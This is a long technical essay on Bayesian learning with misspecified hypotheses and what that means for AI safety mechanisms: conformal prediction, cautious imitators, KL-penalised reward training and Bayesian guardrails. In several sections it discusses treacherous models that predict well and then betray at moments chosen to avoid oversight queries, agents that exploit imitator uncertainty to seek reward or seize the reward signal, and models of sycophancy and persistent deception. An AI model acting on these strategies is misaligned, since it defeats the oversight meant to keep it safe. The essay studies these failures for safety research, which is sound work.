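*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, gives a guarantee that doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Suppose a program predicts the final cost of orders. Its designer sets aside 99 past orders that the program has not trained on, measures the prediction error on each, and finds that the 95th smallest error is $12. For each new order, the program outputs a range from $12 below its prediction to $12 above.

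The only assumption is that the 100 orders are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new order's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with probability at least 95% it is among the 95 smallest, in which case the range contains the true cost. If the program predicts costs badly, the ranges are wide but still contain the true cost at least 95% of the time.

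That 95% is an average over orders. If 4% of orders come from a supplier who always adds large hidden fees, the range can be wrong for every one of that supplier's orders without violating the guarantee. A designer can calibrate the ranges separately for each supplier, but has to identify the relevant groups in advance. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that when inputs vary continuously, guaranteeing coverage at each input without further assumptions requires ranges of infinite expected width. The 95% average also does not apply to orders that a purchasing agent selects for their low predicted cost, because these are more likely to be orders whose cost the program underestimates.

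Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès removed the need for exchangeability in 2021. Their adaptive version widens its ranges after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. For any sequence of orders, even one that an adversary chooses, the share of misses approaches the target. With a 5% target and an adjustment step of 0.01, the share is between 4% and 6% after 10,000 orders.

But a method can achieve this without learning anything about costs, by giving an infinitely wide range for 19 orders and an empty range for the twentieth. The adaptive version must also miss sometimes, because after a long run of successes it keeps narrowing its ranges until one misses. It allows roughly 500 misses in 10,000 orders and does not control which orders are missed. If the company uses the upper end of each range to decide what it can afford, one miss could bankrupt it before the method widens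 the next range.

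## What does a Bayesian learner come to believe when every hypothesis is false?

Without using any beliefs about the world, conformal prediction limits how often its prediction sets miss the true outcome. A Bayesian learner relies on its posterior to make predictions, judge their certainty and choose actions. If its hypothesis class contains the truth, a short proof shows that the truth's posterior probability will probably never get close to zero. Without realizability, the learner can become very confident in one false hypothesis, or switch between several and be very confident in each.

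### Why the truth keeps its weight

Let w be the truth's current weight, μ(z) the probability that the truth gives to the next observation z, and M(z) the probability that the learner's mixture gives to it. Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's weight by μ(z)/M(z), so it multiplies the inverse weight 1/w by M(z)/μ(z). The observation z occurs with probability μ(z), so the expected new inverse weight is

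Σ μ(z) · (1/w) · M(z)/μ(z) = (1/w) · Σ M(z) ≤ 1/w.

A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which no shareholder can expect to profit. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Applied to the reciprocal of the truth's weight, this means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 1/1,000 and δ is 1%, the floor is 1/100,000. The result holds even if the observations are not independent.

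Bengio and colleagues also show that no higher floor holds in general. In their example, the truth gives the first observation a probability of δ, a rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. That observation occurs with probability δ. If the truth's prior weight is small, its weight then drops to about δ times the prior and stays there.

The proof needs realizability to cancel μ(z), because the first μ(z) is the probability with which z really occurs and the second is the probability that a hypothesis in the class assigns to it. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a coin, one that it lands heads with probability 0.4 and the other that it lands heads with probability 0.6. The mixture then gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the second hypothesis is true, one flip multiplies its inverse weight by an expected factor of 0.6 × 0.5/0.6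 + 0.4 × 0.5/0.4 = 1. If the coin is fair, the expected factor is 0.5 × 0.5/0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5/0.4, or about 1.04 rather than 1, so the proof no longer works.

### The closest false hypothesis

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when every hypothesis is false and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, then under some technical conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, explain why using two hypotheses. Each observation changes the log of the ratio of the two hypotheses' weights, on average, by the difference between their divergences. In the earlier example of a supervisor who forbids a kind of order with probability 0.8, the hypotheses 0.5 and 0.75 had divergences of 0.193 and 0.007 nats. If these are the filter's only hypotheses, 0.75 is ahead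 by about 19 nats after 100 verdicts, or more than 100 million to one.

That is the better of the two hypotheses for nearly any purpose, but in other cases the hypothesis with the smallest divergence can be the more dangerous one. Suppose the filter also observes whether each order was fraudulent, which happens once in a thousand orders. Hypothesis A assigns the correct probability to the verdicts (0.8) but a probability of one in a million to fraud. Hypothesis B assigns the correct probability to fraud but 0.75 to the verdicts. A's divergence is 0.0059 nats per order and B's is 0.0070, so the posterior concentrates on A. After a million orders, A's log-likelihood exceeds B's by about 1,100 nats, even though there have been about a thousand frauds and A predicted one.

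The learner can also be wrong about how certain it should be. With a correct model and plenty of data, a 95% *credible interval*, a range to which the posterior gives 95% probability, contains the true value about 95% of the time. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a misspecified posterior still centres on the value closest to the truth in KL divergence, but its intervals lose this property. For example, suppose the supervisor forbids half of all orders but decides on them in batches of ten, giving every order in a batch the same verdict. A filter that assumes the verdicts are independent treats 1,000 decisions as 10,000. Its interval for the share of forbidden orders is about three times too narrow and contains the true share only about 46% of the time. More verdicts narrow the interval further but don't raise this percentage.

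### Certainty that changes sides

Berk's result does not determine how the posterior is divided among hypotheses that are equally close to the truth. If the coin is fair and the learner considers only 0.4 and 0.6, each head adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the log odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log odds therefore follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, they are typically about 100 steps from zero, or 40 nats, which means odds of more than 10^17 to one in favour of a false hypothesis. The learner has about a 91% chance of being more than 99% certain of one of the two.

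The learner will later become just as certain of the other hypothesis. The log odds have about a 94% chance of returning to zero between the 10,000th toss and the millionth, and with probability 1 they return infinitely often. If the learner's class also included the fair coin, even with a prior weight of one in a million, the fair coin would typically overtake the other two hypotheses within about a thousand tosses.

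Misspecification also slows learning when one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a learner whose only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, the 0.2 hypothesis is almost never ahead after 50 tosses. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.2 hypothesis is level or ahead about 10% of the time after the same number of tosses.

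If the observations are not independent, there may be no closest hypothesis. An example is the earlier coin that gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with a learner that assumes independent tosses with an unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely at first, the learner follows *Laplace's rule*, which gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. The share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so the learner's forecast has no limit. After a million tosses, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.0005, but the next run moves its centre by about 1/3. In each run, the learner considers the wrong side more likely for about the first third of the tosses. In a run of a million, that is more than 300,000 wrong predictions in a row. Even so, at the end of each long run its average log loss is about the same as that of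 the best fixed bias in hindsight, as the mixture bound guarantees.

### How the guarantee wears away

Few learners face a coin like this one, and many have a hypothesis that is nearly right. Suppose a hypothesis ν has prior weight w, and at every step its prediction is within ε nats of the truth's in KL divergence. By the mixture bound, the learner's total log loss exceeds ν's by at most ln(1/w). Over T steps, ν's expected total log loss exceeds the truth's by at most εT. Adding the two gives

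total expected prediction error ≤ ln(1/w) + εT,

where the error at each step is the KL divergence between the truth's prediction and the mixture's.

When ε = 0, this is the bound for the realizable case. In their work on sequence prediction, Lattimore and colleagues prove versions of that bound that hold with high probability as well as on average. For w = 2^−100 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 69.3 nats, and the second exceeds it after about 69,000 steps. After ten million steps, the bound is over 10,000 nats.

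Safety depends on how often the bound permits a large error. Giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads is an error of about 0.02 nats. The learner can make about 3,400 such errors on average over its whole life if ε = 0, but with ε = 0.001 the bound permits one about every 20 steps indefinitely.

The floor under the truth's posterior weight has a weaker version for any false hypothesis ν that never gives an observation less than e^−ε times its true probability. After T steps, ν has given the whole sequence at least e^−εT times its true probability. Ville's inequality limits how far the mixture's probability can rise above the truth's, so with probability at least 1 − δ, ν's posterior weight always stays above δw·e^−εT, where w is its prior weight. With ε = 0.001, this worst-case floor halves every 693 steps. If the observations are independent and ν is closer to the truth than any rival, Berk's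 result implies that ν's weight eventually approaches 1.

### When the best hypothesis loses

A Bayesian learner can take an extremely long time to settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen gave a Bayesian learner data in which the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four features, plus noise. The learner chose among linear models with up to 50 or 100 features, all of which falsely assumed that the noise has the same variance everywhere. A random half of the data points had no noise, and their features and outcomes were all exactly zero. The noise in the other half had twice the overall variance. The learner's models still included one with the right linear rule and the overall variance, and this model was the closest to the truth in KL divergence.

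When Grünwald and van Ommen used data with constant noise, the learner did very well. When the data included the zeros, it gave too much weight to models with far too many features. With up to 50 features, its average squared error over the first hundred data points was about three times that of the right rule, and it was overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 features than with 50. They suspect that with infinitely many features it would never recover. They do not prove this, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

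The mixture bound does not rule this out. It guarantees a log loss close to that of the best model, but a mixture can predict well without resembling any of its members. For example, an equal mixture of two coins with heads probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 predicts a fair coin perfectly, although both hypotheses are wrong. Similarly, models with many uncertain coefficients all predict zero at the noiseless points, where every feature is zero, but their predictions differ elsewhere. Their mixture therefore has lower predictive variance at the noiseless points than at the others, which matches the real noise better than any single model does. The mixture has low log loss but gives a poor estimate of the linear rule.

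Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is a *tempered posterior*, which raises the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power η between 0 and 1, called the *learning rate*, before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 1 the learner is an ordinary Bayesian, and with η = 0 it never learns. They choose η with the SafeBayes algorithm, which goes through the data in order for each candidate rate. At each point, it calculates the average log loss of a single hypothesis drawn from the tempered posterior, where an ordinary Bayesian would use the log loss of the mixture. It then picks the rate with the lowest total. Hypotheses that predict badly on their own raise this total, even if their errors cancel out in the mixture.

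In the experiments with the zeros, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as with constant noise, which is nearly as good as anyone could expect because half the points carried almost no information. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing the learning rate failed. The evidence is still limited because Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they picked an especially nasty example and do not know how common such problems are in real data. The theorem behind SafeBayes also requires the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to an outcome to be bounded, and linear models with normally distributed noise do not meet this condition.

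A lower learning rate can correct overconfidence. For the supervisor who decides in batches of ten, a rate of 0.1 counts each batch once and restores the 95%. Jewson describes several ways to set the rate, such as matching the intervals' actual coverage, but notes that in general no single rate can correct the intervals for all parameters. Lowering the rate also adds no new hypotheses. At a rate of 0.1, the learner with the fair coin moves its log odds by 0.0405 per toss, so it takes a million tosses instead of 10,000 to become equally certain of a false hypothesis.

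### False beliefs that produce their own evidence

In all of these examples, the data do not depend on what the learner believes. But an agent's beliefs determine its actions, which determine the data it sees. Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* as a strategy and a belief that meet two conditions. The strategy is optimal given the belief, and the belief puts all its weight on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, averaged over actions according to how often the agent takes them.

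One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticizes each student's first performance and then sees a second one. The two performances are actually independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor wants good second performances but incurs a penalty for criticizing an above-average first performance or praising a below-average one. Suppose this penalty is twice the first performance's distance from the average. All of the instructor's hypotheses assume that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback plus noise, so they leave out regression to the mean, the tendency of poor performers to do better the next time and good ones to do worse, whatever the instructor does.

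In equilibrium, the instructor believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43. Criticizing everyone who scores below 0.88 (81% of students) then seems worthwhile, although the best policy is to criticize only the lower half. Teaching more students only confirms these estimates.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. In another example, a monopolist can charge $2 or $10. It would sell an average of 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, but all of its hypotheses understate how sensitive demand is to price. After a long time at $2, the best-fitting hypothesis predicts sales of 10 units at $10, for revenue of $100 instead of $68, so the monopolist raises the price. It then earns only $20, and the new data lead it back to $2. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which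 it charges $2 in 35 periods out of 36. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that if an agent cares only about the immediate payoff and a further condition holds, the frequencies of its actions can converge only to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even if the actions themselves keep changing.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems, starting with *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The paper's agent can agree or give an honest correction, and human raters then approve or disapprove. Each of the agent's hypotheses has a single parameter θ. Agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so no hypothesis allows both to win approval most of the time.

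Suppose raters in fact approve of 90% of honest answers and 60% of sycophantic ones, but the agent assumes the two rates sum to 100%. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get 40%, and continues to agree. An agent that is always honest sees 90% approval and stays honest. Both behaviors are equilibria. The agent tends toward agreeing if it has agreed more than 80% of the time so far, and toward honesty if it has agreed less. If both approval rates are below 50%, the agent switches back and forth, because each behavior makes the other look better. The agent is certain to settle on honesty only if raters approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of sycophantic ones. With a correct model, it would be enough for honest answers to have the higher approval rate.

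This result depends heavily on the single parameter. An agent that estimated the two approval rates separately, and sometimes tried both kinds of answer, would find that honesty does better. Xu and colleagues report that their predictions fit the behaviour of six families of language models, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, so the fit is weak evidence that the models have beliefs of this form.

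Xu and colleagues' model of deception needs fewer special assumptions. Suppose the agent's payoff is 10 for successful deception, 5 for honesty and −40 for getting caught. Deception then has a higher expected payoff than honesty only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If the true chance is 30% but the agent's hypotheses go no higher than 5%, its belief settles at 5%, and it goes on deceiving however often people catch it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the range of the agent's beliefs matters and the size of the penalty does not, but under their own formula the penalty matters too. If the payoff for getting caught is −200 instead of −40, deception is better than honesty only when the chance is below about 2.4%, so an agent that believes the chance is 5% stops deceiving.

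An agent's actions can also sustain a false belief even when the hypothesis class contains the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies an agent that learns how an outcome depends on its own choices, such as how sales depend on advertising. Suppose average sales are 10 + 2x when the company chooses advertising level x, which costs x²/2, so the best choice is x = 2. An agent that believes average sales are 11 + x will choose x = 1. It then expects sales of 12 and gets 12 on average, so it sees no evidence that it is wrong.

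The agent could learn the true slope only by varying its spending, but its spending settles as its belief does, and the total information about the slope stays finite. Kaji and colleagues prove that if the agent's choice is a smooth function of its posterior and responds to changes in the estimated slope that it cannot check against current data, it almost surely never learns the truth. They expect this result to apply to AI agents that repeatedly make the same decision and maximize each period's payoff separately. An advertiser could avoid the problem by deliberately trying other amounts, at little cost. Experimenting is much less attractive when an untried action may lead into a trap.

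## Does Bayesian imitation stay safe if the demonstrator is outside the model class?

An agent that imitates a careful demonstrator needs to experiment less, because it can ask the demonstrator to act whenever it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues designed a Bayesian imitator of this kind for environments that never reset, where a single mistake may be irreversible. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, and its safety proof assumes that one of them is exactly right.

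### How the imitator picks an action

At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It computes a posterior over the demonstrator models. Only actions that the demonstrator chose count as data.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a *top set*. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of all models at least as probable, itself included.
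3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose a supervisor can approve an order, reject it or ask for a discount, and three models of the supervisor have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With α = 0.1, the imitator leaves out the third model because its weight is less than a tenth of the total. For the next order, the first model gives the three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it approves with probability 0.5, rejects with probability 0.2 and asks for a discount with probability 0.1. It queries the supervisor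 with the remaining probability of 0.2.

If the true model is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action with higher probability than the demonstrator would. Including queries, an action's total probability can be up to 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of a query. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

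Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. The first theorem limits querying. If |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over the imitator's whole life is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The query probability θ must therefore go to zero, but the total number of queries may be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes of these probabilities would sum to about 2.6, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. The proof bounds the squared disagreement among the top models on the steps where the imitator queries. Those steps occur with probability θ, which turns the square into a cube.

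According to the second theorem, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This follows from the supermartingale argument for the true model's posterior weight. To make this probability high, the designer has to set α well below w without knowing w, and a lower α makes the limit on queries much weaker.

In a third theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove that bad events which are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator are also unlikely under the imitator. As long as the true model is in the top set, the probability of any course of events under the imitator is at most its probability under the demonstrator multiplied by 1 + θ for every step. Queries become rare, so this product grows slowly enough for the result to hold. The theorem also assumes *fairness*, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. A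 supplier who submits fraudulent orders only when the supervisor is not involved would violate this assumption.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency. Three clients ask for restaurant recommendations, and the demonstrator randomly decides whether each recommended restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client quits if the recommendations become 100 times more probable under some other set of probabilities than under the one the client wants. With α = 10^−14, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Clients ask for a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of the requests.

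The theorems guarantee far less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10^50. The actual sum was at most about 487 on average, since cubing a probability never makes it larger. The bound on the probability of a bad event drops below 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is less than about e^(−6 × 10^19), so even an event the demonstrator has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing could become certain without contradicting the theorem. The second theorem is much more informative here, as it limits the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set to about five in a billion.

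### What breaks when no model is true

If the demonstrator is outside the class, w is zero and all three theorems guarantee nothing. The top set then protects against a bad action only if one of its models happens to give that action a low probability. Suppose every top model gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.2 in some rare situation. The imitator then takes the action a fifth of the time, so it has an 89% chance of taking it at least once in ten such situations. It gets no warning, because the models agree about the action, and it does not learn from the mistake, because its own actions are not data.

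A class that contains a safer model can still end up in this position. Suppose one order in a thousand comes from a sanctioned company, and the supervisor rejects all of these and 80% of ordinary orders. Model A is right about ordinary orders but gives a 20% probability to approving an order from a sanctioned company. Model B never approves those orders but gives ordinary orders a 75% probability of rejection. While both models are in the top set, B prevents the imitator from approving a sanctioned company's order without querying the supervisor. But A predicts the supervisor's answers better overall. If the models start with equal weights and α is 10^−14, B drops out of the top set after about 106,000 orders, and the imitator then follows A alone and never queries again.

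The travel agency example shows how misspecification can do damage even when no model looks dangerous. Suppose the demonstrator wants many vegetarian options for the first client exactly half the time. The models with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 fit equally well. While both are in the top set, the imitator answers "yes" a third of the time, "no" a third of the time and otherwise queries, so the overall share of "yes" is correct. Each query doubles one model's weight relative to the other's, and either model is equally likely to gain. After about 2,200 queries on average, one model's weight is more than 10^14 times smaller than the other's, and that model leaves the top set.

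The imitator now has a single model for this client, so it stops querying and receives no more data about the client's wishes. Its share of "yes" answers stays permanently at 1/3 or 2/3. A client who wants a share of 1/2 and applies the same test as the others would quit after about 80 more recommendations. The Bayesian learner with the fair coin could still switch models later, because it observed every toss.

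### Does safety carry over from the best approximation?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They suggest that if the best approximation in the model class rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator plausibly won't cause them often either.

Part of the safety guarantee is easy to prove even if the demonstrator is outside the model class. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, so its probability of taking a harmful action is no higher than under every model in that set. One safe model is therefore enough to keep the imitator safe, whether or not that model is true, as long as it stays in the top set.

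A nearly true model can stay in the top set for a long time, because the weaker floor for false hypotheses limits how fast its posterior weight can fall. If it never gives the demonstrator's action less than e^−0.001 times the true probability, then with probability at least 99% it stays in the travel agency's top set for about 14,000 queries. The agency needed only 487, so a mismatch this small would probably have been harmless there. But without realizability nothing limits the number of queries, so the designer can't know in advance whether 14,000 is enough.

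The suggestion also depends on what "best" means, since model A predicted better in the example with sanctioned companies but B was safer. B is fragile because it gives some actions zero probability. If the supervisor presses the wrong button once and approves an order from a sanctioned company, B's weight falls to zero permanently.

### Hypotheses that predict well until they betray

Michael Cohen presented the imitator on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The *inner alignment* problem is that a search for good predictors may find a program with goals of its own. Such a program could predict accurately so that the search keeps it, then make a false prediction when this serves its goals. Commenters on the post call this a *treacherous* model. One of them, Rohin Shah, gives the example of a model that simulates an alien civilization whose members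 realize they are in a simulation and plan a betrayal.

Realizability is a strong defence against treacherous models. If the true model is in the top set, a treacherous model cannot make the imitator do anything the demonstrator would not do. Its false prediction only triggers a query to the demonstrator, whose answer lowers the model's weight. Cohen argues that the usual reason for doubting realizability does not apply, because an imitator can be bigger than the person it models and doesn't have to model the whole world.

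Koen Holtman shows why the choice of α is crucial by considering ten billion equally probable models that have all made the same predictions so far. With α = 10^−4, the top set includes only 10,000 of them, so the true model is almost certainly left out. If those 10,000 all betray at once, nothing prevents the betrayal. With α below 10^−10, the top set includes every model, so the true model is in it and blocks the betrayal.

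Paul Christiano objects that the imitator may need too many queries. Suppose there are N models, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one decision, not identifiable in advance, all the false models recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single false model disagrees with the rest. The imitator cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to query every time. The number of queries therefore grows like 1/w, where w is the prior weight on the true model, and this could be astronomically large for a realistic model of a person.

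Cohen agreed about this case but called it preposterous as a description of the real world. Early queries should refute most false models quickly, which is also why the paper lets the demonstrator act alone at first. Safety then depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' total weight to the true model's, which Cohen expected to be manageable. A treacherous model has to compute the truth and also compute when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler by itself. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the shortest program that generates it. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the true one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one.

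A difference of 100 bits would be enough to defeat the imitator in the travel agency. The true model would start with about 10^−30 of the weight of the treacherous model, which is below α = 10^−14, so it would not be in the top set. Lowering α to 2^−100 would include it, but the factor 1/α³ in the limit on queries would then be about 10^90.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would betray. Cohen thought that many of them would choose the same few important moments, so one query would expose them all. Christiano answered that the imitator is sure to query when many models betray at once, so a competent model would choose another moment. He argued that if there are a billion such models and the designer can make a billion queries, the designer should expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for betrayal.

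Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that needs fewer queries when the demonstrator is deterministic and there are only two actions. The designer must know an upper bound m on the total prior weight of treacherous models and a lower bound on w. The learner predicts an action if the models not yet refuted favour it by a weight of more than m, because the treacherous models alone cannot produce a margin that large. It also predicts if all the remaining models agree, and otherwise it queries. It makes on the order of log(1/m) + m/w queries. For m = 10^−6 and w = 10^−9, that is about a thousand, where Christiano's case could require a billion.

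Kosoy's first rule for predicting does not require any model to be true, but it assumes that the honest models are safe when the learner combines them. The second rule does require a true model, because without one all the remaining models could agree on the same mistake. Christiano accepted the sketch for deterministic people but gave significant probability to m/w being 2^100 or more. Kosoy also pointed out that neither scheme protects against a model that does harm through the physical side effects of running it, since both control only its predictions.

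Evan Hubinger objected that the paper had assumed the problem away by making the imitator a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this after Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can select a treacherous model. But he still doubted that real training resembles Bayesian updating. Training a neural network usually produces one model, the easiest to find, and networks from the same process tend to make the same errors, so it is "cold comfort" that the class contains a correct model. Vlad Mikulik raised a similar worry about correlated errors, and Cohen replied that he claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning. A designer who replaces the top set with ten trained networks therefore needs one of those ten to be right, which is a much stronger assumption than realizability for all the networks that training could have produced.

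Kosoy thought the realizability assumption was a bigger weakness of the result than the gap between Bayesian learning and neural networks. She proposed training a predictor on artificial worlds drawn from a prior, with a reward for abstaining when it is unsure. If the real world is effectively another draw from the same prior, the predictor cannot distinguish training from use, and training on n worlds reduces its chance of failure to the order of 1/n. Hubinger replied that any useful system will receive information that reveals whether it is in training or in use, such as the current year. In a realizable setting the artificial worlds would contain such information too, so his objection is really that no prior a designer could write down would resemble the real world closely enough.

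### Rewards that exploit the imitator's uncertainty

Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's policy, measured by KL divergence. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty is unreliable if the imitator is Bayesian, even if its model class contains the true demonstrator.

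An agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and the imitator, still unsure, gives it a probability of 0.1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is then only about 0.001 nats. An agent that matches the imitator exactly, and so also takes the action 0.1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

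The main theorem concerns unprecedented events. Any demonstrator model can be modified so that, after one such event, it switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the modification adds 100 bits to the program, the modified model has at least 2^−100 times the original's prior weight. The two models make identical predictions until the event, so past data cannot change this ratio. After the event, a mixture over all such programs therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least a 2^−100 share of its predictions. The agent can wait for the event and then follow the reward-seeking policy for the rest of its life, at a total penalty of about 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per step over a million steps.

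More training data hardly helps, because it only slightly lengthens the simplest description of the next unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The argument is most worrying if the reward is imperfect and getting nearly maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, they found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that an agent trained with rewards exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results. They note that the experiment does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, which the theory also requires.

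The proposed remedy is to measure the penalty against the cautious imitator from the earlier paper. If the true model is in the top set, any action the person would never take has probability zero under the imitator, so the penalty for taking it is infinite. The remedy could not be tested because the cautious imitator requires too much computation. It also relies on realizability, and reward training makes misspecification more dangerous. If every top model gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.2, the imitator alone takes it a fifth of the time, but an agent rewarded for the action can take it every time for a penalty of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

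### Errors that grow with the length of the task

When the learner only approximates the demonstrator, its errors can also accumulate. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator that errs at a rate of ε per action in situations the demonstrator encounters may have a total error of up to T²ε over T steps, because it may be wrong at every step after its first mistake. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is 10 errors. A better training method reduces the bound to Tε, or 0.1 errors, if the imitator can recover from its mistakes.

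Language models imitate by predicting text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi et al., 2025) studies how misspecification affects this method. It compares the learned model's distance from the true distribution over whole sequences with that of the best model in the class. In the worst case, the ratio of these distances grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. If the best model's distance is 0.0001 and the sequences have 1,000 tokens, the guarantee for the learned model can be no better than about 0.1, ignoring constants.

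Part of the cause is that logarithmic loss is extremely high for some small errors. Suppose a model is perfect except that it assigns zero probability to a token that people use once in a million tokens. It is right on 99.9% of 1,000-token sequences, but its loss becomes infinite the first time the token appears, and training then selects a model that is slightly wrong everywhere. Model B was vulnerable to a single slip by the supervisor for the same reason.

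Changing the training objective may help somewhat, but Rohatgi and colleagues see little hope that any efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They find an improvement for a class of linear models using specialized techniques. They are unsure whether their measure of misspecification is the right one for training language models, so the result does not show that real models make errors this large.

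Their paper leaves open whether access to the demonstrator would remove the barrier. The cautious imitator has such access, but Li's lower bound for reinforcement learning suggests that even an expert who answers every question correctly may give little help to a learner whose class does not contain the expert's policy.

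## Can a Bayesian guardrail limit the probability of harm if its theories are wrong?

An imitator can't be more useful than the demonstrator it copies. Bengio and colleagues instead let any agent, however capable, propose actions, while a separate Bayesian *guardrail* estimates the probability that each action will cause harm and blocks the risky ones. Like the cautious imitator, the guardrail uses a top set, and its safety proof assumes that one of its theories is true.

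### The most alarming plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio illustrated the idea in a 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot must choose between two doors, and two theories fit everything it has seen. The first predicts that people die if the robot goes left and that the robot gets cake if it goes right. The second predicts that the robot gets cake if it goes left and that nothing happens if it goes right. If the theories are equally likely and the robot acts on one of them at random, it has a 25% chance of killing people. If it considers both, it goes right, because neither theory predicts a death there.

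The guardrail applies the same reasoning to many theories. For each proposed action, it finds the highest probability of harm that any theory in the top set predicts, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold C.

Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm does not exceed the guardrail's estimate at any step or for any action, even if the observations are not independent. The bound holds because, as with the imitator, the true theory stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guardrail includes it when taking the maximum. For w = 1/1,000 and δ = 1%, α has to be below 1/100,000.

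This limits the risk of each action separately, so the designer has to choose C with the number of actions in mind. If C is one in a million and the guardrail approves 10,000 actions, the total probability of harm is at most 2%, with 1% from the actions and 1% from δ. If C is 10%, an agent that takes 25 actions at the limit has a 93% chance of doing harm.

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that requires no choice of α. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its predicted probability of harm and uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. Suppose the true theory has weight 0.6 and predicts harm with probability 1%, while a rival has weight 0.3 and predicts 5%. The products are 0.006 and 0.015, so the guardrail uses the rival's 5%, which overestimates the harm. The rule can underestimate harm only while some rival has more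 weight than the true theory. With enough independent data, the true theory will have more weight than any rival, but the theorem does not bound how long this takes, so a designer cannot tell whether the guarantee already applies.

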